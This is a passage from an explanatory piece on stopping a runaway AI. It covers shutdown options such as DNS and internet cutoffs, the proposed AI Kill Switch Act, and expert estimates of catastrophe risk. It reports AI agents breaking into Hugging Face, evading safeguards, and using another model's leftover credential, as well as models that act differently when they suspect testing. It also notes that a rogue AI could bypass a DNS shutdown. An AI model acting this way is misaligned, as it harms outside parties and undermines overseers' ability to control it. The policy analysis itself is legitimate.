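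A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces a pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. The strongest effects cover a fairly small area, so Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The walls of a data centre might protect the computers inside, while the power grid that people need to survive could be badly damaged. Nobody can find out how well this would work without doing it. The explosions would also look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack to other nuclear powers, which might respond in kind.

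In theory, shutting down the internet would keep an AI system from spreading or coordinating its copies. Egypt's government did something like this within its own country in January 2011, when it had the few large internet providers there disconnect almost everyone for about five days. No such small group controls the worldwide internet, so American officials would need the cooperation of many companies outside the United States to shut it down.

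Vermeer finds that the most practical target is the domain name system, which converts website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. American organisations run nine of its 12 top-level operations, and the other three are in allied countries. But many computers keep their own copies of the addresses, so most lookups would still work for about a day after a shutdown. An AI system could also use the numerical addresses directly, since names exist mainly for people's convenience. Physically cutting the connections would require action at hundreds of sites, and traffic could still go through private cables and satellites.

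Vermeer points out that an internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise this without the internet. Hospitals, banks and power companies would also be trying to work offline.

The remaining option is to release software that fights the rogue AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the AI needs. Another would hunt for the AI and delete it. This second kind would have one advantage, because people could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to take over computers without permission. But software capable enough to win might itself be hard to control, and restrictions meant to keep it safe could make it lose.

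A modest precedent is Welchia, a computer worm that somebody released in August 2003 to try to remove another worm, Blaster, and repair the flaw Blaster had used. Welchia worked on some machines, but even against a target that could not adapt, it produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including Air Canada's and the US Navy's.

Vermeer thinks the anti-AI software is more likely to work than the other options, but considers it highly speculative. He concludes that the existing tools may all be ineffective, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on making plans with other countries. His study leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, which he thinks would usually be better when officials know where the AI is. His pessimistic conclusion therefore applies mainly to an AI system that has already spread around the world, and much less to one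 that is still in a few buildings.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, in July 2026 with support from both parties. Under the bill, the companies themselves would disable or slow down their systems. The name is slightly misleading because, as the German broadcaster DW points out, nobody would install a physical switch.

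The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. It would cover companies that operate such a system, offer it to others and earn at least $500 million a year from such technology. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down.

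The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a serious incident has occurred. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that protects civilian networks, and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn its users and confirm that it had obeyed, and the agency would check that it had.

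A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. Five days without an answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

California's Senate Bill 53, which is already in force, is a useful comparison because it covers similar companies but relies on disclosure.

| | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | California's Senate Bill 53 |
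|---|---|---|
| Models | Computing power for development worth over $100 million | Over 10²⁶ calculations in training |
| Does loss of control count if nobody gets hurt? | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reports | 15 days after the company becomes aware | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Can the government order a shutdown? | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $20 million a day for disobeying an order | $1 million per violation |

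A $20 million fine is about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company the bill covers, and about 15% of the daily revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year. The fine would hurt either company, but the government could impose it only after giving notice and offering a hearing, so it would not force an unwilling company to obey in the first few hours.

The bill defines an incident broadly enough that officials would not have to wait for deaths before acting. The definition includes sabotaging a shutdown, hiding from a monitor and pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. Unintended behaviour also counts if it kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

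However, the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. An exclusion makes sense because companies might run demanding tests less often if every bad result could lead to a federal order. But the Hugging Face break-in and nearly all the incidents Bouke collected happened during training or testing. Read literally, the bill could leave out most of the cases that prompted calls for such a law.

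A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that a sandbox with a route to the internet is not controlled. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that its test falls under that term. Congress could solve this by excluding only behaviour whose effects stay inside the test.

The bill would also do little about the agent in Colgan and colleagues' example. The medium-sized firm that runs it probably earns too little for the bill to apply. The developer probably earns enough, but it has no way to stop the firm's copy. Colgan and colleagues think current proposals generally share this flaw, because they deal with who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

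Another plan, described in an opinion article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, would set a seven-day reporting deadline and give the federal department receiving the reports 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents. The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to fully shut down the models they controlled. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine the company if it doesn't comply. All of these measures work through the company that provides the model, so they share the limits of the June order.

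If Congress does not pass Lieu's bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, he will have to introduce it again.

### The case against a switch

The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the bill would cause the kind of disaster it is meant to prevent. The argument has some merit, because a system that can turn off an important model for everyone is an attractive target for hackers and foreign states. Forbin's team sealed Colossus partly for this reason. The damage someone could do by turning off a model would grow as power companies and hospitals came to rely on it more.

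This is a reason to protect the switch and perhaps to divide control of it. It is a weaker reason to have no switch at all, because developers that serve models to the public already have ways to take them offline. To divide control, a company could require two people in different places to approve a full shutdown while letting any duty officer pause a single job.

A legitimate shutdown could also do great harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Turning off a widely used model might have similar effects if organisations had no replacement ready. Lieu's bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving essential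 work to an older version. But a hospital that had never practised working without its agents would still be unprepared for a shutdown.

Governments could abuse the power as well. Egypt's 2011 shutdown was an attempt to stop protests, and an official who wanted to silence a company or its customers could describe almost any odd behaviour by a model as pursuing an unintended goal. Lieu's bill would require the company to obey an order before challenging it. This is reasonable in an emergency, when a few days of delay could be disastrous, but a false claim could keep a service offline for a week or more before a court looked at it. The required report to Congress would help somewhat, though a short time limit on every order, which only a judge could extend, would help more.

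Finally, a switch can make people careless. A ministry might connect its agents to more systems because it believed it could always turn them off. In September, OpenAI needed its automatic shutdown and only then discovered that it did not work. Knight Capital's trading controls failed only months after its chief executive had certified them. A government that wanted to rely on a switch would have to use it regularly on real systems and accept the disruption.

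### Who sets the limits of a military model?

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed that a government and its supplier may disagree about the purpose of control. Anthropic's terms barred using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the model for any lawful purpose.

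The talks broke down in late February. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for spying or sabotage. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

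The Pentagon argued that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. An elected government answers to voters and courts, and a commander cannot rely on a supplier that might object in the middle of a war. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose targets on their own, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible. Both had a point. The company's limits leave the government without full control of a system it depends on. Removing them would give the government more control, but one of the few outsiders able to refuse it could no longer do so.

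In practice, the Pentagon had alternatives. DW reports that the Pentagon signed new and expanded contracts with many of the largest AI companies and describes the military as becoming an "AI-first fighting force". Being able to change suppliers is a form of control, but it works only if the new supplier's model can do the same job and the armed forces have not built everything around the old one.

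None of this settles how much a person must do before a weapon fires. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement covers only that decision, and the person making it may still depend on AI for all the evidence, as Petrov depended on his satellites.

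Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

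Neither country has explained how the other could check such a promise. An inspector can count missiles, but would struggle to tell whether an officer had considered a recommendation or just pressed a button.

In September the two governments announced a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, which may be more useful in practice. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Washington could use the channel to say that nobody had ordered the attack and to ask for help stopping it, though Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe them.

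## How likely is it, and why do experts disagree?

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so the probability of one is a judgement, not a measured frequency. Someone who puts it at 5% thinks a catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the one marked ball from a bag of twenty. People in the field call this estimate p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that, depending on who is speaking, "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Such forecasts are also very hard to score, because if the century ends without a catastrophe, forecasters who said 1% and 20% can both claim to have been right.

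Forecasters can make their guesses more disciplined by breaking the claim into steps, or by putting one precise question to many people.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to break the risk into steps. It considers AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy, and that also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. Each percentage in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

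| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Thorstad | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% | 75% | 77% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that look good enough to use | 40% | 58% | 0.1% | 75% |
| 4. Some of those in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 30% | 90% |
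| 5. This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% | 0.00002% | 44% |

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports their figures, which date from 2023. David Thorstad, a critic of power-seeking arguments, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, reviewed the original report.

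Carlsmith gives the third premise only 40% because he expects testing to catch many dangerous systems, and because companies face lawsuits and regulation if they sell them. If the third premise is true, he thinks the fourth probably is too, since the least careful companies will use risky systems and the others will feel pressure to follow. But he thinks people would more likely than not recover from a trillion dollars of damage, since that is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

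Together, the first four premises give the chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage, which is about 14% on Carlsmith's figures and 10% on the superforecasters'. So they nearly agree on how likely people are to badly lose control of some AI systems. They differ mainly over whether people would regain it. They also disagree about the last premise, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question of ethics. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so someone who hopes that AI systems would put the future to good use without us might not count losing control as one.

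In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his total to above 10%. He has never claimed that it is very precise. Optimistic and pessimistic inputs gave him totals from 1% to 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also warns that most of the people he discusses the subject with were already worried about it.

### How splitting a claim changes the answer

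The superforecasters gave the whole claim a 1% probability when they estimated it directly, five times the result of multiplying their separate answers. Kokotajlo's direct estimate was 65%, while multiplying his separate answers gives 44%.

One explanation is that people do not fully imagine the earlier premises coming true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, despite every warning and every reason to prevent it, that would be evidence that institutions respond badly, so the chance that they fail again should be higher than it seems today. Nate Soares makes this objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He assigns 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises in a three-premise version of the argument, which multiply to 77%, and suspects that even this is too low.

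People are also reluctant to give any single step towards catastrophe a very high probability, so each extra step lowers the estimated risk. The same habit raises the estimate if the steps describe survival. If a safe outcome requires four things to go right, and a cautious forecaster gives each an 80% chance, the implied chance of disaster is 59%. The forecaster Eli Lifland complains in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith's framing biases readers towards low estimates because it asks how catastrophe happens rather than how the world reaches lasting safety.

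Using fewer steps can also distort the estimate, because it can hide conditions that the argument needs and because the conjunction fallacy makes a vivid story seem more likely than it is. The most sensible check is to estimate the risk with both many steps and few, and to treat a large gap between the results as a sign that neither is reliable. Carlsmith tried shorter and more positive versions of his argument and got about 5% each time, though by then he was used to his six premises.

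### Who answered, and what they were asked

The most useful recent survey is LEAP, a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from May and June. The question was whether AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts answered once assuming that AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and once assuming that it can match or beat the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

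Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, with no date | 5% |
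| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP's experts | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| 241 AI models | November 2026 | Same as the 2023 survey | 10% |

None of these questions measures loss of control exactly. LEAP's question would include a war fought with AI weapons that stayed under human control, but not an AI takeover that killed no one.

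The spread within a group can matter more than its median. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, while the models' ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models' agreement is weak evidence, because they probably learned the answer from published surveys and from one another's training data. Kauk also warns that the models may convey a consensus that does not exist among people.

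Survey estimates depend heavily on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question before the event began, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who expect no catastrophe have little reason to attend such an event. Similarly, most of the 59 safety leaders had chosen their careers because they thought the risk was high.

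Survey results also depend on how the question is asked. A team at University College London asked researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" According to Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, about 3% of 3,718 answers named existential risk, 4% named alignment and control, and 11% named malicious use. This is consistent with the 5% median, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about nearer-term harms such as fraud.

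*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sounds much more alarming. Its 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk, and for 18 of them they saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if things continue as they are. But a loss of over $100 billion counts as catastrophic, even if nobody dies. The figures are hard to combine because some of the 18 risks surely overlap. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. LEAP's experts saw no more than a one-in-four chance by 2031 of an AI event that cost $100 billion or killed 50 people. Even allowing for overlap, the two groups seem to expect very different things over the next five years.

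Past accuracy does not tell us whom to believe. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict a wide range of developments. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a separate exercise with 22 people, in which the worried participants put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

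### From "no guarantee" to "normal technology"

In its first report, the United Nations' 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, growing evidence that they sometimes don't, and no reliable method of keeping control over highly autonomous systems. The panel does not estimate how likely a loss of control is. The report came out on 1 July, a week before OpenAI's agents began organising themselves. It represents a broad consensus, though members did not have to endorse every point.

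The lack of a guarantee is not enough to estimate how likely a failure is. Engineers cannot guarantee that a bridge will stand, but they can estimate how often similar bridges collapse. Nobody has published a comparable rate for AI agents in ordinary use, which is the main reason the panel's finding matters.

The *International AI Safety Report* takes a similar position but says more about the present. Its 2025 edition, quoted in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), found broad agreement that AI could not yet cause a loss of control. Experts disagreed about the next several years, with some considering it implausible, some likely, and others unlikely but serious enough to prepare for. The 2026 edition, published in February, still judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities, but noted that they were getting better at working on their own.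 The July break-in does not refute this judgement, because the report defines loss of control strictly, but it does make the judgement look less secure, since agents evaded safeguards at two companies for days.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the most developed case against expecting catastrophe. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. An invention transforms little until it has become a product and people have changed how they work, which usually takes decades. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique, summarises another part of their argument, that people and organisations hold most of the control and that controlling AI will become a growing share of human work. On this view, an AI agent gets power only if somebody gives it power, and there is time to notice mistakes.

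In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor clear up common misreadings of their view and compare it with *AI 2027*. They have also published a list of points on which they agree with several of that scenario's authors, including that nobody has solved alignment and that AI should not control critical systems. They therefore disagree with the worried side mostly about speed and how people will respond.

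Slow adoption protects people from AI products, but it protects them much less from what happens inside a laboratory. OpenAI's research model had no customers when its agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex, tightly connected systems such as nuclear plants will have accidents however careful their operators are. If he was right, AI may be a normal technology and still be unsafe.

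Some of the people building AI have become more worried. In September, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, spread widely online. Many people learned from it that AI researchers routinely debate the odds of extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then proposed that laboratories agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

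These insiders have seen models that outsiders have not, which is a good reason to listen to them. Company leaders may also benefit from talking about the risk, if it leads to rules that suit them or makes them seem to own something immensely powerful. Self-interest is a less convincing explanation when the speaker is an employee who gives up a job.

Senior American officials have been more dismissive. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". That August, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that the pessimists had been wrong to predict a rapid take-off, because several companies' models were overtaking one another and none had pulled far ahead. Competition makes it harder for one system to dominate, but it does not ensure that rival systems will check each other. In the UK AISI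 incident, an OpenAI model used a credential that an Anthropic model had left behind. President Trump's confidence that people can always stop AI is also somewhat at odds with his government's order in June to withdraw two models, though the order was aimed at foreign users and may have had more to do with misuse than with loss of control.

### How far the evidence of 2026 should move each side

AI capabilities have grown faster than most forecasters expected. In the first LEAP survey (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Spreading the 60% evenly over the years gives about a 5% chance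 of this happening so soon.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check a proof, so this is weaker evidence about AI's ability to run a ministry. Still, it gives anyone who thought the risk was remote because powerful AI was decades away good reason to consider the risk substantially more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, as late as May, the median expert did not expect AI to outperform most professionals at nearly all desk work until 2050, assuming it happens this century.

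Faster AI progress does little to settle the dispute about catastrophe. If we treat Carlsmith's first two premises as certain and keep his other figures, his estimate rises from 5% to just under 10%. The same change raises the superforecasters' estimate only from 0.2% to 0.3%, because they already thought it likely that someone would build such systems.

The summer's incidents are evidence about the third premise, which concerns how hard safe systems are to build. Suppose such incidents are twice as likely if the premise is true, which seems fair given how permissive the tests were. Carlsmith's probability for the premise then rises from 40% to 57%, and his total to about 14%. The newer Claude models almost never attacked outsiders in UK AISI's simulations, which could cancel most of that increase. But they often suspected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary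 use. Until somebody measures how often agents break rules in ordinary use, a total between 10% and 14% would be reasonable for someone who starts with Carlsmith's other numbers.

The events of 2026 should also make people who are nearly certain of disaster somewhat less confident. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, OpenAI's staff succeeded once they tried to stop them, and ChatGPT's safeguards made such break-ins far rarer in later experiments. If this evidence is half as likely in a world where safe systems are much harder to build as in one where they aren't, Soares's 95% for that premise should fall to about 90%. One weakness of starting out so confident is that such evidence moves the estimate by only a few points.

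The superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree mainly about how well institutions would recover from a failure, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI paused its training in September and built a faster way to stop its models, and the US government showed in June that it could withdraw a model quickly. But OpenAI had let a run continue after an alert in June, and California's new law covered none of the rogue attacks. The superforecasters' figures imply that people would recover from a trillion-dollar failure 19 times in 20. Nine times in ten is easier to defend after this year's events. Using that figure doubles their overall estimate, but the estimate stays below 1% even with the other changes, because they also doubt that warnings would be ignored long enough for such a failure to occur.

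All this evidence changes either side's estimate by a factor of two or three, but the estimates initially differed by a factor of about 25. A larger failure would narrow the gap. Realistic drills could also narrow it, with much less harm, by showing whether officials and companies can regain the control they have given up over a network.

Even if the two sides agreed on the odds, they could still disagree about who has to prove what. A 1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity amounts, on average, to about eight million deaths. Regulators do not let a company sell a drug or fly a new airliner until it has shown that the product is safe enough, and many worried researchers want the same rule for frontier models. Opponents reply that nobody can prove a disaster won't happen, and that delay would also lead to deaths if AI would have found new treatments. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma"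 in which clear proof may arrive too late to act on. The amount of proof required should depend on the measure. A pause that officials can lift after three weeks, as they did with Anthropic's models in July, should require much less proof than a permanent ban.
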